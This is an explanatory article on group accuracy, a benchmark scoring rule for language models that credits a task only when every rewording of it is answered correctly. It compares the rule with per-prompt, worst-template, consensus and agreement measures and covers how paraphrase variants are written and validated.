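# Group accuracy: counting a task correct only when every rewording is answered correctly

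## What ordinary accuracy leaves out

Group accuracy scores a language model on sets of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. A set counts as correct only if the model answers every prompt in it correctly. This rule is stricter than the one behind most published accuracy figures and, unlike those figures, measures whether the model still answers correctly when the wording changes.

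A language model takes in a prompt, which is text and sometimes images, and produces text in reply. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems with reference answers. They give each prompt to the model, mark the reply right or wrong, and report the share of right replies. Each problem usually appears in only one wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of 15 models with publicly available weights, describes this as the dominant way to benchmark language models.

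Almost any question can be worded in several ways. *Question Answering* (Diekema, Liu and colleagues, 2000) reproduces an example from an early evaluation, in which "Who was Jane Goodall?" is followed by four rewordings, including "What is Jane Goodall known for?" and "Why is Jane Goodall famous?" The task is the underlying question, however it is worded. Each of the five prompts, including the original, is a variant, and the five together are a group. A paraphrase is a variant that changes the wording but keeps the meaning and the correct answer.

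Per-prompt accuracy is the share of all prompts that the model answers correctly. Group accuracy is the share of groups in which it answers every variant correctly.

### Two models with the same 80%

Suppose we test two models, A and B, on a benchmark of five tasks, each in four wordings (W1 to W4), for a total of 20 prompts.

| Task | A: W1 | A: W2 | A: W3 | A: W4 | B: W1 | B: W2 | B: W3 | B: W4 |
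|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Right | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In this example, two models answer five tasks, each worded four ways. Model A answers four tasks correctly in every wording and the fifth in none. Model B answers one task correctly in every wording and misses one wording of each of the others. Both answer 16 of the 20 prompts correctly, a per-prompt accuracy of 80%. Group accuracy is 80% for A, which gets every wording right on four of the five tasks, and 20% for B, which does so on one. These are the highest and lowest group accuracies possible with four wrong answers, because the errors must affect at least one task and can affect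 at most four.

As the bottom row shows, both models would have scored 80% if the benchmark had included only one wording of each task, whichever wording its designers picked. Repeating the test in a second wording and comparing the totals would not have separated the models either. Averaging over all four wordings also gives them equal scores, because an average depends only on how many ticks are in the table, not on which rows they are in.

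Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, give a similar example with five paraphrases of each problem. They describe three patterns of results, all with an overall accuracy of 80%. In the first, the model answers either all five paraphrases of a problem correctly or none of them. In the second, it has 80% accuracy on every problem. The third mixes the two, and they expect most real models to resemble it.

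The totals stay so steady because gains offset losses. Between the first wording and the second, Model B goes from wrong to right on task 2 and from right to wrong on task 3, so two of its five results change but its score stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies at any size. Say a model answers 800 of 1,000 tasks correctly in their original wording. A researcher rewrites all 1,000, and the model now fails 60 tasks that it had right and succeeds on 60 that it had wrong. The new total is again 800, although 120 individual results have changed and only 740 tasks came out right both times. In general:

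- change in the total = gains − losses
- number of results that changed = gains + losses
- tasks right in both wordings = original total − losses

Gains are added in the first line, so they can cancel losses there, but they do not appear in the third line. If both totals are 800, the number of tasks answered correctly in both wordings could therefore be anywhere from 600 to 800, and finding it requires matching the individual results task by task. Gains and losses will be about equal whenever the new wording is about as hard as the old one on average, as one would expect of a faithful paraphrase. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found this cancelling in real models and call the steady score "a statistical byproduct of offsetting errors".

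### What a user, a firm and a researcher each need to know

For someone who asks a question once, in one wording, per-prompt accuracy is a good guide, provided the benchmark's wordings resemble the ones people really use. By that measure, A and B are equally good. But if two people put the same randomly chosen task to Model B in two different wordings, there is a 40% chance that one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. This never happens with Model A. The inconsistency does give B's users a small advantage, because anyone who rephrases a factual question and gets a conflicting answer learns that at least one of the two answers is wrong. A's users get no such warning on task 5 if the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

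An average over wordings also gives each wording equal weight, but people don't use them all equally often. Their phrasing depends on their dialect, cultural background and command of the language, which is why Faghih and colleagues regard sensitivity to wording as partly a matter of fairness. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, consider users such as a visually impaired person who relies on an assistive device to answer questions about images. That person needs to know the accuracy on questions phrased the way they would phrase them. Neither an overall average nor group accuracy provides this, though it could be calculated from the data in a benchmark with several wordings per task.

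A firm automating a process has a different problem, because it will meet many wordings of the same request and may have nobody checking the replies. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that many automated workflows and critical tasks can include a language model only if people are highly confident that it will finish the job without failures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines reliability as the ability of an item to "perform as required, without failure" over a given time, as quoted by Princeton University researchers in a comment to the agency.

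By that standard Model A is far easier to use, even though both models made the same number of errors. The firm can give it the first four kinds of request and keep the fifth for its staff. Model B handled only the first kind without error in the test, so the firm would have to give up four fifths of the automation to avoid the other errors by sorting requests by kind.

This reasoning assumes that the firm using the model doesn't control the wording. A firm that writes the prompt itself, as a template with blanks for the details, can test B on each task, keep a wording that works, and get all five tasks right, one more than A gets right in any wording. Per-prompt accuracy on the chosen template then matters most, and group accuracy measures how much might go wrong when somebody edits the template. This risk is real, at least for small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moving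 the task instruction elsewhere in the prompt changed accuracy on classification tasks by tens of percentage points.

Researchers usually want to use an accuracy score to draw conclusions about what a model knows or can work out. Srikanth and colleagues point out that a correct answer to one phrasing is evidence that the model can handle that phrasing, but leaves open whether it can handle the problem in another form. They compare this with testing a child on addition. If the child gets a word problem that comes down to 7 + 7 wrong, the teacher cannot yet tell whether the child misread the story or failed to add. Similarly, if a model solves 80 of 100 reasoning problems, the score doesn't show how many of the 20 failures come from misreading and how many from bad reasoning. Correct answers may also depend on how a problem is phrased, and Kelly and colleagues warn against mistaking "lucky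 surface wording" for competence.

Testing each task in several wordings makes the inference more reliable. Model A's four failures on task 5 suggest that it lacks some knowledge or skill the task requires. Model B answered every task correctly in at least three wordings, so a missing fact is a poor explanation of its errors. B may well know more than A even though its group accuracy is a quarter as high, because the 20% doesn't measure how much of the material B has learned.

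Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the split between understanding the words and solving the problem is an assumption. It probably holds better for some tasks than for others. For example, rewording an arithmetic problem so that its facts appear in the order the solver needs them may make both the reading and the reasoning easier, so an error on the harder wording can't be attributed to only one of them. Even so, a researcher can use the rows of the table to rule out explanations that fit the total equally well.

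### From rephrased questions to group scores

Evaluators collected rewordings well before they began scoring them as a group. In 2000 NIST ran a question-answering test as part of TREC-9, the ninth in its series of evaluations of text-search systems. Systems had to find short answers in a large collection of news articles. NIST's assessors wrote 193 rewordings of 54 of the 500 base questions, between one and seven for each. According to NIST's *TREC-9 QA Data* (2002), the new questions were meant to be "semantically identical but syntactically different" from the originals. The Jane Goodall questions come from this set.

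The same assessor judged all the variants of a question, but NIST scored each variant independently and did not compute a score for the group. NIST also acknowledged that some rewordings had slightly changed the meaning of the question, a problem that has affected such tests ever since. For example, a system could reasonably give different answers to "Where is the location of the Orange Bowl?" and "What city is the Orange Bowl in?"

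In 2019, Shah and colleagues introduced an all-or-nothing score for visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it. They drew 40,504 questions from an existing benchmark, one per image, and had people write three rephrasings of each. The writers saw the original question and its true answer, and had to keep that answer correct. Other annotators checked the 121,512 rephrasings and sent 1,320 of them back for rewriting. With the originals, this made about 162,000 questions in groups of four.

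For these groups, Shah and colleagues defined a "consensus score", which at its strictest setting gives credit only when the model answers the original question and all three rephrasings correctly. One model they tested, MUTAN, answered about 57% of individual questions correctly, but got all four versions right in about 33% of the groups. The researchers took drops like this as a sign that the models did not understand language well enough. The scores alone don't show that, because any model that makes mistakes will score lower when it has to be right four times.

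The present name came four years later, when Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) contrasted "group-based accuracy" with "instance-based accuracy" in *BRAINTEASER*, a benchmark of lateral-thinking puzzles. Each puzzle had two extra versions, one a paraphrase and the other moved to a new setting with a new answer, so from the start the name covered groups that changed more than the wording. In 2024 Srikanth and colleagues studied rewording alone, using 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. They measured how often a model gets two phrasings of a problem both right or both wrong, so a model that gets every phrasing wrong receives full marks for consistency.

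By 2026 the all-correct rule had become part of a wider effort to measure reliability and went by several names. Faghih and colleagues call it strict accuracy or "reliable capability". Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, apply it to elementary tasks in families of four prompts. Their main reliability score also requires the model to be right on four separate attempts at each prompt, or sixteen correct answers per family.

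## The scoring rule and the measures it is confused with

Take a benchmark of N tasks, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers variant j of task i correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

group accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ xᵢⱼ

The minimum for a task is 1 only when every variant in its group scores 1, so a single wrong answer makes the whole task count as wrong. If all groups are the same size, replacing the minimum with the mean of each task's results gives per-prompt accuracy.

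### One rule under several names

Many papers use this formula under another name, which often reflects how the prompts in a group differ. Some benchmarks use altered variants, which change the names, numbers, setting or correct answer as well as the wording, but still test the same skill. *DynaMath* (2024), which has ten versions of each of 501 mathematics questions about images, calls the score worst-case accuracy. *UGMathBench* (2025), which randomises undergraduate mathematics problems, calls it effective accuracy.

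In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) turned problems into short programs that generate new versions. Under their measure, functional accuracy, a model gets credit for a task only if it solves the original and every new version. One original problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other in a random arrangement of the letters of SIXTEEN. GPT-4 solved it but only one of three versions with other strings of letters, so it gets no credit for the task.

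Because one failure settles the result, a tester can skip the remaining variants of any task the model has already failed. Srivastava and colleagues used this shortcut to measure functional accuracy on the whole MATH benchmark. They converted only 2,060 of its 5,000 problems, enough to cover every problem that any of their models had solved in its original form. The shortcut doesn't work for measures that give partial credit.

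*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applies the rule to groups of slightly different inputs, which may have different right answers, and calls it contrast consistency. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) give the example of a pair of questions, one asking whether the plant genus Marsilea or Brabejum has more species and the other asking which has fewer. A model that always answers "Marsilea" gets one question right, so it has 50% per-prompt accuracy but gets no credit for the pair. Johnson and Marasović also warn that researchers use "consistency" to mean several different things. A "consistent" model may be right every time, or it may only give the same answer every time.

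*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports the reverse of group accuracy. Its score, RF@5, counts the questions for which at least one of five paraphrases causes the model to fail.

Taking the minimum over rewordings also works when replies are graded on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had a judge model estimate the probability that each reply was better than a reference reply from GPT-4 Turbo. They took the lowest probability across eleven wordings of each request, then averaged these minimums over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29% over all wordings, but 9% when only the worst wording of each request counted.

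### Requiring k right answers at a time

The consensus score of Shah and colleagues fills in the steps between per-prompt accuracy and group accuracy. For a group of n variants, list every subset of k variants. CS(k) is the share of those subsets in which the model answers all k correctly. If it answers c of the n variants correctly, then for that group

CS(k) = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The benchmark's score is the average over groups.

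Model B from the first section answered one task correctly in all four wordings and the other four tasks in three wordings each. At k = 2, each of those other four tasks scores 3/6, or 50%, because three of the six possible pairs of wordings leave out the one B got wrong.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task with 4 of 4 right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task with 3 of 4 right | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
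| Model B, average of five tasks | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Model A, average of five tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At k = 1 the score is per-prompt accuracy, and at k = n it is group accuracy. In between, CS(k) is the group accuracy to expect if the researchers had collected only k of the wordings, chosen at random. It therefore allows a fairer comparison between a benchmark with ten variants per task and one with four, by using k = 4 for both. (The similar-looking pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same prompt are all correct, keeps the wording fixed.)

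In Shah and colleagues' figures, CS(1) is a little higher than ordinary accuracy because they count any answer with more than zero credit as correct, while the standard score for visual question answering gives some answers only partial credit. The model MUTAN had a standard score of about 50% over all four wordings (59% on the original questions and 47% on the rephrasings), but its CS(1) was 57%.

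### Other measures of the same answers

The table below shows several measures for the two models, assuming that Model A gave the same wrong answer to all four wordings of task 5.

| Measure | Credit for a task with c of n variants right | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt accuracy | c/n | 80% | 80% |
| Group accuracy | 1 if c = n, otherwise 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Any-variant accuracy | 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 80% | 100% |
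| Majority vote | 1 if the most common answer is right | 80% | 100% |
| P_C | (c/n)² + (1 − c/n)² | 100% | 70% |
| Agreement: most common answer | share of variants that produce it | 100% | 80% |
| Agreement: pairs | share of pairs of answers that match | 100% | 60% |

**Agreement** is how often the answers to different variants match, whether or not they are right. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) measure it as the share of variants that produce the most common answer. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) uses the share of answer pairs that match. Papers using different measures can therefore report quite different agreement for identical answers. If three of four answers match and one differs, agreement is 75% by the first measure but 50% by the second, because only three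 of the six pairs match.

Neither version requires an answer key, so a model that is consistently wrong can score as well as one that is consistently right. Model A gets full marks for agreement on task 5 because it gave the same wrong answer all four times. If it had given four different wrong answers instead, its agreement would have dropped to 85% by the most common answer and 80% by pairs, but its group accuracy would have stayed at 80%. In Nalbandyan and colleagues' tests on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, two versions of Llama 70B had nearly the same agreement across prompts, 72% and 70.8%, but the second was 6.6 points more accurate.

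Nalbandyan and colleagues say that if two models are about equally accurate, the one that repeats its wrong answers is arguably preferable. Model A appeals to a firm that wants to automate some requests for a similar reason, since its failures all fall on the same tasks. But this argument works only once accuracy is known. Agreement is also meaningless when variants are altered so that their correct answers differ, because a model that gives the same answer to all of them must get at least one wrong.

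Some studies compare only two wordings and report how often results changed, a rate that depends on which changes they count and what total they divide by. In the first section's example, a model got 800 of 1,000 tasks right, then lost 60 and gained 60 after a rewording. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) divides correct-to-wrong changes by all pairs, which would give 6%. Faghih and colleagues calculate flip rates only over tasks the model first got right, which would give 7.5%. The share of answers that changed at all is at least 12%, and higher if the model also swapped one wrong answer for another.

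**P_C**, from Srikanth and colleagues, is the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. They define it for problems with two possible answers, where two wrong answers must be the same. If θ is the share of a task's paraphrases that the model answers correctly, then

P_C = average over tasks of θ² + (1 − θ)²

For the four tasks on which Model B got three wordings right, this is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The remaining task scores 1, so the average is 0.70. Squaring θ assumes the two wordings are drawn with replacement, so the same wording can be drawn twice and match itself. If the two wordings must be different, Model B's results match 60% of the time. The gap shrinks as groups include more wordings.

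A P_C of 70% is close to the minimum for a model with 80% accuracy. P_C is lowest when every task has the same share of correct paraphrases, which at 80% accuracy gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Srikanth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting P_C alongside accuracy. They also split the variance in correctness into a part within tasks, which they attribute to paraphrasing, and a part between tasks. By their formulas, 94% of Model B's variance is within tasks, compared with none of Model A's.

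**XParaCon** measures how much accuracy varies between wordings. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, puts three wordings of each multiple-choice question to a model, each with the answer options in eight different orders. Each wording thus has an accuracy between 0 and 1. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies for each question, averages it over all questions, and converts the result to a logarithm:

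XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A higher score means less variation, and each extra point means the average standard deviation is half as large. With one attempt per wording, Model B would score about 1.5. Model A's standard deviation is zero on every task, so its score is infinite, as it would be for a model that got everything wrong. Choi's formula doesn't specify whether the standard deviation divides by n or by n − 1. With three wordings, dividing by n − 1 lowers every score by about 0.3. The choice doesn't affect rankings within one study, but it could mislead someone comparing scores from two studies.

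### Majority vote and any-variant accuracy

Model A scores well above Model B on group accuracy but below it on majority vote and any-variant accuracy. The latter two measures give some indication of what B could do with help.

Majority vote is the accuracy of a system that asks the model each question in several wordings and returns the most common answer. Model B never misses more than one wording of a task, so its majority vote is always right. But on factual questions, Faghih and colleagues take the vote over grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) rather than answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to two of five wordings and a different wrong answer to each of the other three. The majority grade is "incorrect", although the most common answer is right.

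Any-variant accuracy counts a task correct if the model answers at least one rewording correctly. Faghih and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows, and call the difference between it and group accuracy the "reliability gap". This gap is the share of tasks on which the model answers some rewordings correctly and others incorrectly. It is 80% for Model B and zero for Model A. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, though, and a user can benefit from a correct answer only if there is a way to recognise it.

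These measures can give very different results for the same set of answers. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 369,837 questions in six wordings each. It was right on all six wordings for 44.3% of the questions and on at least one for 79.4%. Its average accuracy across wordings was 63.9%, and its most common answer was right for 67.4% of the questions. Watson and colleagues call the 44.3% and 79.4% figures the lower and upper bounds. Part of the gap between them comes from random sampling of the replies rather than from the wording.

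### Worst-template accuracy

It is easy to confuse group accuracy with the lowest score that a model gets on a whole benchmark when researchers change the instructions. In such tests, researchers write several instruction templates and insert every question into each of them. If variant j of each task uses template j, the accuracy with that template is

Sⱼ = (1/N) × Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

and worst-template accuracy is the smallest Sⱼ. Both measures take a minimum and an average, but in the opposite order. Worst-template accuracy averages over tasks and then picks the worst template for the benchmark as a whole. Group accuracy picks the worst result for each task, which may come from a different template each time, and then averages.

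If W1 to W4 in the first section's table are templates, Model B's worst-template accuracy is 80% and the difference between its best and worst templates is zero. Nothing seems wrong by those measures, but its group accuracy is 20%.

The difference can only go in this direction, because group accuracy can never exceed worst-template accuracy:

1. For any task i and any template j, the minimum of the task's results is no greater than xᵢⱼ, because a minimum cannot exceed any of the numbers it is taken from.
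2. Averaging both sides over all tasks shows that group accuracy is no greater than Sⱼ.
3. This holds for every template, including the one with the lowest score, so group accuracy is no greater than worst-template accuracy.

If the model gets a task right with every template, it also gets that task right with its worst template. Group accuracy and worst-template accuracy are equal only if the model's worst template makes it miss every task that it misses with any other template. This is true of Model A, which misses task 5 with every template.

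The same proof applies to the versions of an altered benchmark. *UGMathBench* reports that every model's effective accuracy was lower than its accuracy on each version. The inequality guarantees that it could not be higher, so the size of the gap is the informative result.

Real models can also have nearly the same accuracy across prompts while their answers to individual problems change. Nalbandyan and colleagues tested Mistral Large 123B on the MATH benchmark with ten prompts. Its accuracy averaged 70.9% and varied by no more than 3.2 points. Only 69.7% of the pairs of answers to the same problem matched, and on about 40% of the problems, fewer than eight of the ten answers were equivalent.

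Cao and colleagues criticise tests that vary only the instruction, partly because the best instruction may differ from one case to the next. Another limitation is that worst-template accuracy, unlike group accuracy, requires every task to use the same set of templates. If someone paraphrases each question separately, the third paraphrase of one question doesn't correspond to the third paraphrase of another, so there is no shared template to score.

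### Which summary suits which use

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that no single summary of a model's results over many prompts suits everyone. They tested 20 models with large sets of paraphrased instruction templates and proposed three summaries for different users:

- **Best template.** The highest Sⱼ suits a developer who can fix the template for one application. The developer should check the chosen template on fresh examples, because the best of many scores may be partly luck.
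- **Average over templates.** Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this to developers who are presenting a new model, because one unusually good or bad template then has little influence.
- **Combined score.** This is for choosing a model for a platform with many applications, or a chatbot that must cope with varied prompts. It equals best × (1 − (best − average)), so a model loses credit if its typical template is much worse than its best one.

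These summaries can differ widely. On a rhyming test, the model Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 74% with its best template but averaged 17% across all templates, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − (0.74 − 0.17)), or about 32%. Falcon would be a reasonable choice for a developer who can keep using the best template, but not for a service whose users write their own prompts.

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues suggest using other points in the distribution of template scores. The median shows typical performance, and the 95% quantile shows what an expert prompt writer could achieve. The 5% quantile, a less strict form of worst-template accuracy, is for consumer products whose users aren't expert prompt writers.

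All these summaries are computed from the template scores Sⱼ. Models A and B score 80% with every template, so each has a best, average, combined, median and 5% score of 80%. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average partly to assess robustness to paraphrasing. It reveals a model like Falcon, whose accuracy falls sharply with many templates, but not one like B, which gets different tasks wrong with different templates.

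The all-correct rule is for people who need to know which tasks a model can handle regardless of wording. One example is the firm in the first section, if it doesn't control the wording. Another is a researcher counting the problems a model can solve. A developer who claims that a new model is robust to rewording should report group accuracy as well as the average.

For someone who asks a question only once, per-prompt accuracy is a better guide than group accuracy. Group accuracy also understates what a model can do inside a system that makes up for its errors. If a service rewords each question and takes a vote, majority-vote accuracy is the relevant measure. If the service can test the answers, for example by running code, any-variant accuracy is closer to what it will achieve. Model B scores 100% on both of these measures and Model A scores 80%, so Model B would be the better choice for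 either service.

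## How the variants are written and checked

Researchers usually build a group from a task in an existing benchmark. They decide which parts of the prompt may change, collect rewordings, remove those that barely differ from the original or that change its meaning, and choose how many to keep. Mistakes at these steps can distort group accuracy more than average accuracy, because one faulty variant can cause the whole group to be marked wrong.

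### Choosing what may change

A prompt often has an instruction, which describes the task and the form of the reply, and a question or text to work on. Researchers can reword either. Shah and colleagues had people reword questions about images. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury reworded an instruction to sort news excerpts into four categories and return the result in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Their three paraphrases kept every requirement and added no examples or hints. Most models chose the same category whatever the wording, but their output format was less consistent. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON in 99% of its replies to the original instruction and in 31% to one paraphrase.

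Some variants change more than the wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tests a surface paraphrase alongside prompts that reorder the instruction or add three worked examples. The examples give the model extra information, so group accuracy on a set that includes them measures more than sensitivity to wording.

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) tests 26 types of paraphrase in six families, which include vocabulary, syntax and morphology (for example, a different modal verb). A language model applied each type to the instructions for 120 tasks, and five other models then did the tasks. Changes in vocabulary and syntax brought the largest median gains, at 1.26% and 1.19%. Across all types, the median gain was 1.16% and the median loss was 0.87%.

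Those medians are small, but some individual effects were large, in both directions. On summarisation tasks, morphological changes improved the performance of one model, Command R+, by 23.6% and reduced that of another, Llama 3 8B, by 16.4%. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which reworded the instructions given to models that grade text, likewise found no kind of variation that consistently raised agreement between models. Researchers therefore can't tell in advance which types will be difficult, so a group that mixes several types is a better test than one built from a single type.

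Some of the gains that Wahle and colleagues report may come from added information rather than from wording. In one of their examples, "Determine how people feel about this text" becomes "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral". The second version lists the permitted answers, which could help a model regardless of the phrasing.

### People and language models as writers

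People wrote all the rephrasings in Shah and colleagues' collection, VQA-Rephrasings. The researchers first tried four versions of the writers' instructions on 50 questions. Showing writers only invalid rephrasings, with explanations, produced better work than showing them only valid ones, both kinds, or no examples. Questions in the finished collection average 7.15 words, compared with 6.32 in the source benchmark.

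Language models can write paraphrases on a larger scale. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of each of 52,966 multiple-choice questions. The model refused only 31 questions and produced about 265,000 paraphrases, more than twice as many as Shah and colleagues collected. A general request like this lets the model choose the type of rewording. Faghih and colleagues controlled the type more closely by adding a cue to each request, such as an instruction to reorder the clauses or use a casual tone.

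Neither method necessarily captures how people word their requests. Research on search engines has found over fifty wordings for a single information need, according to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), and language models can reproduce this variety only to a limited extent.

UQV100, a collection of human-written search queries, is useful because its 263 contributors didn't start from anyone else's wording. They read short backstories on 100 topics and wrote their own queries, 5,744 of them distinct. The people who wrote the rewordings in VQA-Rephrasings started from a finished question, which probably drew them towards its vocabulary and structure.

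In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the same backstories and analysed the 77,004 queries the models wrote. One backstory describes a friend who is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A model's query for it included "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term that none of the human writers had used and that the searcher would probably learn only from the results. An automatic count classed 7.4% of the substantive terms in the models' queries as terms of this kind, and human checkers confirmed about two thirds of the cases they examined. Instructing the models to avoid such terms made them less frequent but did not eliminate them.

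The same thing could happen in a question-answering benchmark. A rewording that adds a technical name may make the answer easier to recall, and it will still pass a check that the correct answer hasn't changed. Human writers who have seen the answer, like those employed by Shah and colleagues, could also reveal part of it in their rewordings.

The model can also write as a particular kind of user. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) rewrites the query "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" as a curious child might ask it: "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" A child might well say this, but making a variant more realistic can make it less equivalent to the original. Here, "medicine for sickness" covers far more than antibiotics, so the best answer may differ.

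Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, try to control both. They first decide which users a test should represent, then turn what linguists know about those users' language into rules for the paraphrasing model. A paraphrase must follow the rules, keep the meaning and sound like something a real user would write. They used this method to make five kinds of change to a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes, including a more formal style and a shift into African American English. Accuracy on the paraphrases was lower or more variable for almost all of the nine models they tested.

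### Removing near-copies and checking the meaning

A variant that changes only a comma or one small word adds little to a test. The simplest safeguard is to limit how many words a variant may share with the original, but the more the wording changes, the greater the risk of changing what the question asks. *Hallucination-R1* measured how much the wording differed and whether the meaning stayed the same in paraphrases of questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, using another model to judge meaning.

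| Writer | Kept the meaning | Highly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 55.2% |

Qwen3-8B kept the meaning largely by staying close to the original wording, while Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording but often lost the meaning. The two larger models did well at both varying the wording and keeping the meaning, so a capable model can avoid much of the trade-off.

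Errors of meaning are easy to miss in fluent text. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about simulated scientific data, prints examples from three paraphrasing models. One question covers only cases in which oscillations died out within 269.3 seconds. In Qwen3 4B's version, they "have not yet died out" by then, which selects the opposite cases. Another question specifies a chi-square test at a significance level of 0.01. Gemma 3 27B's version keeps the level but doesn't name the test, so a model answering it could choose a different test and reach a different conclusion.

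A checklist helps reviewers catch such slips. The validators for *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) had to reject a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, changed a number or name, reversed a comparison, or swapped subject and object, but not just because its style differed. They corrected faulty paraphrases instead of discarding them, which keeps groups the same size and keeps hard-to-paraphrase sentences in the test.

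A variant can also be nearly right. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewords the answer options of multiple-choice questions. In a question asking which two terms describe weather, the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" became "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The paraphrase is accurate, but both annotators objected that it no longer consists of two terms. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, annotators rated how far pairs of prompts called for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. Researchers measuring group accuracy have to decide whether to keep each variant, and an average rating doesn't show which ones to remove.

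In Shah and colleagues' second round, annotators rejected a rephrasing if its answer would plausibly differ from the original's or if its grammar was wrong. They flagged 1,320 rephrasings, 1.1% of the total.

Paraphrases written by models can have much higher rejection rates. Chataigner and colleagues had people check paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 against all three of their criteria. The last two columns below combine the rejection rate for each model with the share of rejections that the researchers attribute to a change of meaning.

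| Requested change | Valid: GPT-4o | Valid: DeepSeek-V3 | Meaning changed: GPT-4o | Meaning changed: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 84.9% | 65.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Synonyms | 84.3% | 71.0% | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| Active or passive voice | 76.3% | 74.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Formal style | 91.9% | 88.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| African American English | 63.6% | 80.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Many of the rejected paraphrases were merely unnatural or had failed to make the requested change. But the figures in the last two columns are probably too low, because annotators gave each rejected paraphrase only one label, and failure to follow the instructions took priority over a change of meaning. For instance, when asked to change the voice, GPT-4o often left out large parts of the passage, which annotators counted as a failure to follow instructions.

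Checking by hand is slow, so many researchers automate it. Faghih and colleagues combined a limit on shared words with two automatic checks of meaning, and human annotators agreed with the outcome for 92% to 98% of pairs. Chataigner and colleagues found that no single cut-off on a similarity score separated valid from invalid paraphrases for every kind of change. Their fluency filter also removed many valid sentences in African American English, so they dropped the filter for that dialect, whose speakers the test was meant to represent.

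Lunardi and colleagues inferred from weak, indirect evidence that their paraphrases had kept their meaning. As they added paraphrases, models gave more distinct answers to each question, and adding them in reverse order produced nearly the same curve. But the number of distinct answers can't fall as a group grows, and a paraphrase that changed the question would add new answers too. The similar curve in reverse order suggests only that the early and late paraphrases are similar to each other. Lunardi and colleagues plan to check the paraphrases manually.

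### Group size and the cost of a faulty variant

A larger group covers more of the ways people might phrase a request, but it takes more work to write, check and run. It also gives a model more chances to fail. Groups should therefore be the same size, or researchers should compare them at the same k with Shah and colleagues' consensus score. Filtering can make group sizes unequal. *Hallucination-R1* generates eight paraphrases per question and keeps those that pass the meaning check, so a question with only three paraphrases left is easier to get fully right than one with eight.

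Each extra variant also brings another chance of a defect. Suppose that a share v of variants is defective and that each group contains k of them. If defects occur independently, the chance that all k variants are sound is (1 − v)^k, so the share of groups with at least one defect is

1 − (1 − v)^k

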